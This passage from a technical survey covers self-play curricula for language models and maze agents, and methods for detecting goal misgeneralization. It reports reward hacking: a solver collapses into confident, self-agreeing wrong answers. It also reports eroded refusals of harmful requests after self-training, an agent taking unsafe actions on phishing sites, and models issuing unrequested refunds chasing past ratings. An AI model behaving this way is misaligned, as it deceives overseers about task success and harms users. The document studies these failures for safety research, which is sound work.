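The theorem-proving system provides the clearest case of focusing. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the share of new theorems whose conclusion was a chain of alternatives ("this or that or that") rose to over 80%. These theorems were long and convoluted, and practising on them did not help the solver prove the target theorems. Lean still checked every proof correctly, so the fault lay in the choice of problems rather than the checking of answers. With the Guide, the share stayed close to that in the target theorems, and after 200 rounds a 7-billion-parameter model had solved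 more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model could with four attempts at each.

R-Zero's repetition penalty also protects variety, and removing it lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8. But the penalty compares only the wording of questions within a batch, so a proposer can avoid it by rewording a question or reusing one from an earlier round. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the general problem "diversity illusion" and responds with a penalty that remembers earlier questions and a measure of diversity based on skills. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), the variety of the proposer's questions stopped growing early in training, at about the time the solver stopped improving, and standard measures of diversity did not detect this. Another approach, used in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025),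 is to show the proposer up to five human-written examples before it writes a question.

Disengagement also occurs. Bailey and colleagues found that the proposer can run out of training signal when the solver's attempts lose their variety. A solver that always tries the same proof succeeds every time or never, and the formula gives the proposer no reward in either case. Keeping the proposer fixed did not help, because the solver quickly mastered the problems the proposer could write.

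*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar stall in a system modelled on Absolute Zero. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved slowly by replaying old problems until about step 440, and then stopped improving. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems qualified for training, mainly because the rest were too easy or too hard.

### Problems without a right answer

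Pu and colleagues also studied a failure with no close counterpart in the coevolution experiments. Their solver had to predict what a Python program prints. A validity check ran each program twice and admitted it to training only if it worked and printed the same thing both times. The researchers trained with and without this check. They also varied whether the solver was rewarded for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other answers, and whether the proposer's reward used true outputs. As a control, they repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output.

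| Validity check | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

With the check off and agreement as the reward, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, its answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong. Training then stopped correcting it, because the algorithm learns from differences in reward among answers to the same problem, and identical answers earn identical rewards. In coevolution terms, the solver disengaged while its reward was at the maximum.

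Rewarding the true output did not prevent the collapse in Python. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance, on how the computer displays decimals, or on side effects, so the "true" output was often arbitrary. The artificial language does not allow such programs, and the solver rewarded for the true output stayed near its starting accuracy in that language.

When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the check was off, a proposer that used true outputs sped up the collapse. Pu and colleagues explain that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared answer.

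A partly working check can hide the problem for a while. In runs with agreement as the reward, the researchers admitted a random share of the programs that failed the check. When they admitted 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy stayed at 67%. Test accuracy was still 65% at a 20% share, then fell to 0.4% at 40%, where a broader average over several coding tests still looked normal. Designers should therefore track the gap between agreement and accuracy. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) treats this gap as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

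Pu and colleagues cite evidence that a checker with up to 15% errors does little harm to a model. That evidence need not conflict with the results above, because it comes from fixed sets of problems. When a proposer writes the problems, bad ones that enter training also change what it writes next.

R-Zero has no such check. Its filter removes questions on which the solver's answers agree very little, which often means the question is ambiguous. But a question with two equally natural readings could split the answers evenly, pass the filter and earn the proposer the full reward. This follows from the formula; Huang and colleagues did not count how often it happened.

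### Changes in safety behaviour

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether this kind of training changes how models respond to harmful requests. They used three sets of harmful requests to compare four models before and after training with Absolute Zero. The share of safe responses fell in all 12 comparisons, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points (7.4 on average). The researchers also asked the two models that specialized in code to write malicious programs. The share of these requests refused fell from 31% to 0.6% for the smaller model and from 33% to 5% for the larger one.

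The self-generated problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a separate run of 200 steps, safety declined gradually. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64%.

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and trains on tasks that another model adapts to the agent's current ability. The share of risky test tasks in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The share rose from 18% to 71% on phishing websites but fell in one category, which involved CAPTCHAs.

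Some of the models in the Absolute Zero comparison were base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, so they had less safety training to lose. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with three small models that already followed instructions and refused harmful requests. They trained each one for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with another self-training method, then tested it on 520 harmful requests not used elsewhere in the study. Refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps.

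These before-and-after comparisons do not show that the proposer caused the change. *SEABench* (2026) criticizes earlier work on self-evolving agents for not separating the effects of self-evolution from chance and other causes. It also cites evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training.

They also leave open whether the models learned a proxy goal. One explanation is forgetting, in which training on code changed weights that refusals depended on and nothing in the new problems corrected this. Liu and colleagues' remedy fits that explanation. They identified the internal features that most promoted refusals, under 2% of the total, and penalized changes to them during training. This preserved refusals better than adding a reward for safe answers, with little loss of skill. Another explanation is that the models learned to complete any task they are given,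 since every training problem rewarded an answer and none rewarded a refusal. That would be a proxy goal, but refusal rates alone are not enough to distinguish it from forgetting.

In a different experiment, Shao and colleagues found behaviour that looks more like pursuit of a proxy goal. They gave language models records of past customer-service cases in which refunds had earned high ratings, and some models then offered refunds that nobody had asked for. Across 40 cases of this kind in sales, service, medicine and finance, several leading models chose the action with the best past ratings over the user's or the company's interests more than 60% of the time, but never did so without the records. The experiment shows how a misleading history can affect behaviour, but it does not test what an adversarial curriculum teaches, because the models' weights did not change and no proposer chose the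 cases.

### How far the maze results carry over

The minimax-regret proof assumes that the reward is correct on the levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy. A system that treats the majority vote as the correct answer can violate this assumption. Mishra and colleagues trained models to choose option A whatever the question, and they describe this as a language-model case of goal misgeneralization, though their experiment had no proposer. Suppose a solver has the same habit, the correct option is B, and all of its wrong answers are A. The table gives each proposer's reward for this question, again without the repetition penalty, and assumes that Absolute Zero has a correct answer key.

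| Correct answers out of ten | R-Zero's reward | R-Zero's official answer | Absolute Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | A | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | A | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.8 | B | 0.4 |

If one of the solver's answers is correct, Absolute Zero gives its proposer a high reward, which encourages more such questions, and these would correct the habit. R-Zero gives its proposer little reward in that case, and its filter discards the question. If four answers are correct, R-Zero keeps the question and trains the solver to choose A, which strengthens the habit. In the maze experiments, a teacher could fail to show the mouse displaced cheese, but it could not reward the mouse for ignoring the cheese. This example follows from the two formulas, and no experiment has tested it.

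When a solver learns to agree with itself under R-Zero, the fault lies in the reward, which measures agreement, so this is not strictly misgeneralization. The maze results apply more directly to Absolute Zero and the theorem prover, where a computer checks each answer, but two obstacles remain. First, neither proposer is rewarded for a problem the solver always gets wrong, as the first row of the table shows. Second, unusual problems may be scarce, because a proposer, unlike the random maze generator, writes what its own training makes likely. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that a proposer tends to favour familiar, tidy tasks over rare and demanding ones.

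Even perfect regret-based training on code or theorems would not protect the solver's tendency to refuse harmful requests, because none of those problems calls for a refusal. To protect it, a designer would have to include harmful requests among the problems and reward refusals without relying on the solver's own vote.

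## How to test which goal a curriculum has taught

When self-play training made language models refuse fewer harmful requests, researchers could not tell from the refusal rates alone whether the cause was forgetting or a new proxy goal. Any single score has this weakness. In a maze, a designer can avoid it by building levels on which a cheese-seeking mouse, a corner-seeking mouse and a clumsy mouse would each behave differently.

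### Listing the candidate proxies

The search for proxies starts with the level generator. For each feature the student can observe, the designer checks how often pursuing it would have earned the reward. Any feature that would have worked on nearly every training level is a candidate proxy.

There are often more candidate goals than one would expect. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online discussion post, describes Monster Gridworld, where an agent earns points by collecting apples while monsters chase it. Contact with a monster destroys the agent unless it holds a shield, in which case the monster dies and the shield is used up. Training runs were short and had five monsters. The post lists five possible goals, and the table adds what each one predicts. The last column is a test that the post does not include.

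| Candidate goal | Short run, five monsters | Long run, no monsters left | Seven monsters, five shields already collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples only | Fails | – | – |
| Shields only | Fails | – | – |
| Apples and shields | Succeeds | Keeps taking shields | Takes more shields |
| Apples, plus shields while monsters remain | Succeeds | Stops taking shields | Takes more shields |
| Exactly five shields, then apples | Succeeds | Stops taking shields | Takes no more shields |

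Training rules out only the top two goals. In a longer run, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, which fits the goal "apples and shields". If it had stopped, the designer would have needed the last column to find out why.

The post suggests that agents tend to adopt the simplest goal that works in training, while a commenter suspects that the order of learning matters more. Brown and Young's model predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It gives each feature a value and adds up the values of an object's features. Each stage of training raises the total for the current target to roughly a fixed level.

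Suppose that level is 2 and the agent learns all features equally easily. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A black cross then starts with a value of 1, so training on it adds 0.5 to black and 0.5 to cross. The agent now values red at 1 and black at 0.5. If it were offered a red ring and a black ring, it would choose the red one 62% of the times it reached either ring, even though its latest target was black.

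The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others and for training on one feature to change the value of another. When the researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. The list of proxies should therefore include features of earlier targets, even if they no longer earn reward.

### Building matched levels

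For each proxy, the designer needs pairs of levels that differ as little as possible. For the mouse, both mazes have the same walls and starting square, but the cheese is in the corner of one and elsewhere in the other. If the cheese is 14 moves away in both, the length of the route cannot explain a difference in return.

Moving the cheese does not always distinguish the two goals. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained mice in a version of Cheese in the Corner on an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. At one stage, a typical mouse moved only up or left, towards the top-left corner, but passed through the cheese if it lay on the way. Counting the possible placements of mouse and cheese shows that the cheese lies on a shortest route to the corner in 29% of them. This mouse would get a perfect score on all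 of those levels. A better test puts the cheese below the mouse or to its right.

The designer should also remove unsolvable mazes, since even a perfect mouse would fail them. In the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, about 7% of the mazes from the generator of displaced-cheese levels were unsolvable.

The number of levels matters because some failures are rare. A mouse that fails on 1% of distinguishing levels has an 8% chance of passing all 256 levels in a random sample. It also helps to test every cheese position in a few mazes, which can reveal failures that random sampling would miss.

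### Measuring three returns

The test needs three numbers: the intended return on ordinary levels, the intended return on distinguishing levels, and the proxy return on distinguishing levels. Here the proxy return is a reward for reaching the corner, which the designer calculates for the test but does not use in training. The numbers below are invented.

| Student | Intended return, ordinary levels | Intended return, distinguishing levels | Proxy return, distinguishing levels |
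|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Seeks the corner | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Navigates badly | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The proxy return distinguishes the corner-seeking mouse from the clumsy one, which the middle column alone cannot do. The clumsy mouse's goal remains unknown because it reaches neither target often enough to reveal a preference, so a designer should test it again once it navigates better.

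Two reference students make the numbers easier to interpret. An untrained mouse shows how often a mouse reaches the corner by wandering at random. A mouse trained only on distinguishing levels shows what return a mouse can realistically get on those levels.

A student might also do well on ordinary levels but score low on both measures in distinguishing levels. It could be pursuing a proxy that is not on the list, or it could lack a skill that ordinary levels rarely require, such as travelling a long way down and to the right. A designer can separately count the attempts that reach neither target, as Brown and Young did, and then check whether the mouse got stuck or went somewhere else on purpose.

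Average scores can hide the fact that a student has more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network from the earlier study by Langosco and colleagues, trained with cheese near the top-right corner. The network went to the cheese in some mazes but ignored it and went to the corner in others, so the researchers used statistics to find which features of a maze predicted the network's choice. If a mouse scores 0.5 on both the intended and the proxy goal, a designer should run the same kind of analysis before concluding that the mouse chooses at random.

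### What to log during training

Tests at the end of training can identify a wrong goal, but they can't show why the teacher failed to correct it. Four logs help explain that failure.

The most direct measure compares the share of distinguishing levels among those the student trains on with their share in the generator's output. If they make up 1% of generated levels but 12% of training levels, the teacher is choosing them 12 times as often as it would by chance. This share may later fall because the student has mastered the levels or because the teacher has stopped detecting regret on them. The proxy return on a fixed test set shows which, because it stays high if the student still has the wrong goal.

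Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the share by counting every maze with cheese outside the corner as distinguishing. This worked because their regret-based teachers quickly discarded unsolvable mazes. If a teacher kept them, the count would include levels that cannot correct a mistaken goal.

The rank of distinguishing levels in the buffer matters because a stored level may hardly ever be played. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a buffer of 4,096 levels and a temperature of 0.1, so each level's weight is 1 divided by the tenth power of its rank. If every draw is independent, the top level receives 99.9% of the score-based draws and the second receives 0.1%. Even if each batch contained 256 different levels, one ranked 1,000th would almost never be chosen for its score. It would be played almost only when chosen in the 10% of draws that depend on staleness.

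To measure diversity, a designer can group levels by the best route and the region where the cheese lies, then divide 1 by the sum of the groups' squared shares. Eleven equally common groups give a value of 11. If one group makes up 90% of the draws and the other ten make up 1% each, the value is about 1.2, so the student is training mostly on one kind of maze. This measure is a suggestion and does not come from the maze experiments.

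The last log records estimated and exact regret, separately for ordinary and distinguishing levels. The estimate is harmful if it is roughly right for ordinary levels, say 0.20 when the true value is 0.25, but far too low for distinguishing levels, say 0.01 when the true value is 0.90. An error of the same amount and direction on every level would not change their ranking.

The designer can make this comparison in mazes with a path-finding algorithm, but for a larger environment may be able to make it only in a small copy of that environment.

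The highest return and the critic's prediction need the same discounting. According to *TRACED* (2025), a paper on estimating regret, maximum Monte Carlo uses the highest undiscounted return. On a 60-move route with a discount factor of 0.99, the undiscounted return is 1 but the best discounted return is 0.55. If the critic predicts discounted returns, the regret estimate at the first step would be 0.45 even for a perfect mouse. The teacher would keep favouring long mazes that the mouse had already mastered.

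### Plots of current individuals against ancestral opponents

Testing only the final student cannot show whether it lost the intended goal during training. Coevolution researchers study changes over time with CIAO plots, short for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". After a run, the best individual of each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one, and each result is shown as a shaded cell in a grid. If individuals improve steadily, they beat older opponents by wider margins, so the shading should change smoothly. Regular cycling should produce diagonal bands, because an individual beats recent opponents, loses to somewhat older ones and beats still older ones.

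Real plots rarely look like this. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 published examples. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had a tartan pattern of irregular blocks and lines, but none had regular bands.

They then coevolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players to find out what a tartan plot indicates. When each player consisted of three probabilities, one for each move, the populations cycled regularly and the plot had clear bands. When the players were small programs that responded to the opponent's last move, the populations still cycled, but at irregular intervals, and the plot was tartan. When the researchers let these programs reproduce at random, regardless of their scores, the populations only drifted, but the plot was still tartan.

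The researchers could tell irregular cycling from drift by the order of events. They marked the generations when one population's best player mostly chose rock and those when the other population's best player mostly chose paper. In the cycling run, paper always followed rock, but sometimes appeared without rock before it. Under random reproduction, the events had no clear order.

Disengagement needs a different measure, because a CIAO plot includes only the best individual from each generation and cannot show whether the others all have the same score. Cartlidge and Bullock detected disengagement by plotting the variance of scores within each population, which sometimes fell to zero when one side was easily winning.

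### Master tournaments

A master tournament fills in the rest of the grid by also testing individuals against later opponents. Miconi and Channon used one in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* to study simulated creatures that competed to stay close to a cube. A full tournament over 500 generations would have needed 250,000 contests, so they sampled about every tenth generation, which cut the number to 2,500 and made long-term patterns easier to see.

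In one run, an early champion could beat every opponent sampled throughout it, including those that evolved later. Selection still replaced it, because a newer creature did even better against the current opponent. The other population then evolved a counter-strategy that beat the newer creature but would have lost to the old champion. A CIAO plot would not have shown how good the old champion was, because it leaves out later opponents.

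### Testing every saved student on every saved buffer

A designer can adapt the master tournament by saving the student and the level buffer at regular intervals, then testing every saved student on levels from every saved buffer. With 20 students, 20 buffers, 256 levels per test and up to 128 steps per level, this takes up to about 13 million steps, or 7% of a 200-million-step training run.

The invented example below shows each student's average return as a share of the best possible return. The buffers from 50 and 150 million steps contain mostly mazes with displaced cheese, while the other two contain mostly long mazes with cheese in the corner.

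| Student saved at | Buffer at 50 million | Buffer at 100 million | Buffer at 150 million | Buffer at 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million steps | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100 million steps | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 150 million steps | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 200 million steps | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

During training, the designer would see the scores on the diagonal, which are 0.10, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.50 from top left to bottom right. These scores don't measure progress well because the levels keep changing. Each column shows how the return changes on a fixed set of levels. On the long mazes saved at 100 million steps, the return rises from 0.40 to 0.85 and stays there, so the mouse learned to navigate and kept the skill. On the displaced-cheese levels saved at 50 million steps, the return rises to 0.85, falls to 0.15 and recovers to 0.90.

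The fall suggests that the corner habit returned, but the designer should check this by measuring the proxy return on the same levels. If the 150-million-step mouse reached the corner on 80% of them, it had gone back to pursuing the proxy goal. If it rarely reached the corner either, it had probably lost a skill. The designer would have missed the fall by testing only the final mouse, and would have deployed a faulty mouse by stopping training at 150 million steps.

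A single fall and recovery could still be due to chance. As in the rock-paper-scissors study, the order of events over a longer period is better evidence. The designer could record when displaced cheese becomes rare in training and when the proxy return rises. If the rise repeatedly follows the shortage, and more displaced cheese repeatedly reverses it, that supports the relapse hypothesis.

With disengagement, by contrast, every later student would score close to 1 on the newer buffers if the teacher's levels had become too easy, and every student would score close to 0 if they were too hard. Averages can hide partial disengagement, so the designer also needs the success rate on each level.

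### Testing against other runs

A student can do well on every buffer from its own run because it has adapted to the habits of one teacher. Miconi and Channon compare testing only within a run to confusing a training set with a test set. They tested champions from two runs against champions from both. Several creatures with perfect records against opponents from their own run did much worse against the wider set. One population with no perfect records in its own run turned out to be stronger than a population from the other run that had several.

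The equivalent for a maze-running student is to test it on levels from the buffers of runs with other random seeds. Another teacher may have found cheese positions that the student's own teacher missed. Buffers from a different kind of teacher would be better still, since runs that share a generator and editing rules can miss the same positions.

The test also needs several students, because training can go differently each time. Elliott and colleagues found that, under some settings, only some runs went through a corner-seeking stage.

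### Proxies that are not on the list

All these tests depend on the designer's list. If the designer doesn't think to include the cheese's position, the test levels may all have the cheese in the corner, and a mouse that seeks the corner will pass.

A partial remedy is to freeze the student and search for levels where its exact regret is high, using edits that can change every feature of a maze. Researchers did something similar when they trained new attackers against fixed Go programs. The designer can run this search without a list of proxies, but it finds only failures that reduce the intended return. The designer still has to work out which goal the student was pursuing.

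Levels with no cheese could reveal a preference that the reward has never tested. A mouse that goes to the cheese whenever it is present might still go to the corner when it is absent. Going to the corner would not reduce its reward, so this is not goal misgeneralization in itself, but the designer could treat it as a warning of a possible relapse.

### Looking inside the student

Behaviour alone is not enough to determine what a network represents, because two networks can take the same actions on every test level for different reasons and then act differently on a new one.

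It is easier to test which goal a policy has learned when people can read the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a policy as a decision tree, which lists the conditions that lead to each action. In a small grid where the target was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved, the researchers could see the misgeneralized goal in the tree. They confirmed it by moving the target and the lava, and then obtained a tree that solved the randomized levels. Other kinds of policy behaved the same way, but the researchers couldn't see the problem by inspecting them. The approach is promising for small problems, but a tree large enough to handle complex images might be as hard to read as a network.

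Elliott and colleagues studied how a network changes as its goal changes, using mice trained without a teacher. In a typical run, with the cheese placed at random on 60% of levels, the mouse at first moved up or left with equal probability. It then headed for the corner, taking the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Regret stayed nearly level within each stage and dropped quickly between them. A designer who saw a long plateau could therefore think training had finished while the mouse was still seeking the corner.

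The researchers also estimated each policy's complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more nearby settings of the network's weights give about the same regret. Across 25 runs, the coefficient averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the corner-seeking stage and 329 in the cheese-seeking stage.

Their theory helps explain why a simple proxy can last so long. An idealized learner switches from a simple policy to a more complex one with less regret after about n attempts, where

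n / log n = extra complexity / regret saved.

If displaced cheese becomes ten times rarer in training, the switch reduces regret about a tenth as much and takes more than ten times as many attempts. A teacher that presents displaced cheese more often should therefore make the switch happen earlier. This is an inference, and nobody has proved that ordinary gradient training follows the formula.

The coefficient cannot yet be used to test whether an agent has learned the wrong goal. It rose when the mouse changed its policy, but the researchers identified each stage from the mouse's actions rather than from the coefficient. The estimated coefficient also fell gradually in every run during the cheese-seeking stage, while the policy barely changed. The network was reorganizing internally in a way no behavioural test would have detected, but the coefficient did not show whether this affected the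 mouse's goal.

### What to change

The logs and tests point to different repairs:

| Warning sign | What to change |
|---|---|
| Estimated regret is far below exact regret on distinguishing levels | The regret estimate: calculate the best return directly where possible, or train a separate policy to estimate it |
| The student always or never solves most stored levels | The regret estimate, to favour solvable levels with room to improve, and the edits, to make smaller changes in difficulty |
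| Distinguishing levels score highly but rarely appear | The edits: let them move the cheese and copy useful levels |
| A few kinds of maze fill the buffer | The archive: limit how many similar levels it stores |
| Later students fail on levels that earlier ones solved | The archive: keep some mastered levels in training |
| The student does well on its own buffers but badly on those from other runs | The archive: add levels from the other runs |
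| The student fails on levels that neither the generator nor the edits can produce | The level space: allow the missing feature to vary |
| Regret stays flat because the student cannot see a crucial fact | The level space: make the fact visible, or train on those levels separately |

A low share of distinguishing levels does not by itself show what to repair. If the generator produces these levels and their exact regret is high, the designer should check the regret estimate. If the generator almost never produces them, changing the edits is likely to help more than improving the estimate, because there are few such levels to select.

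After any repair, the designer should test the new student on matched levels they did not use to choose the repair. Otherwise, repeated adjustments can fit the curriculum to the test levels, and a mouse may learn to find the cheese in the tested positions but not in others.
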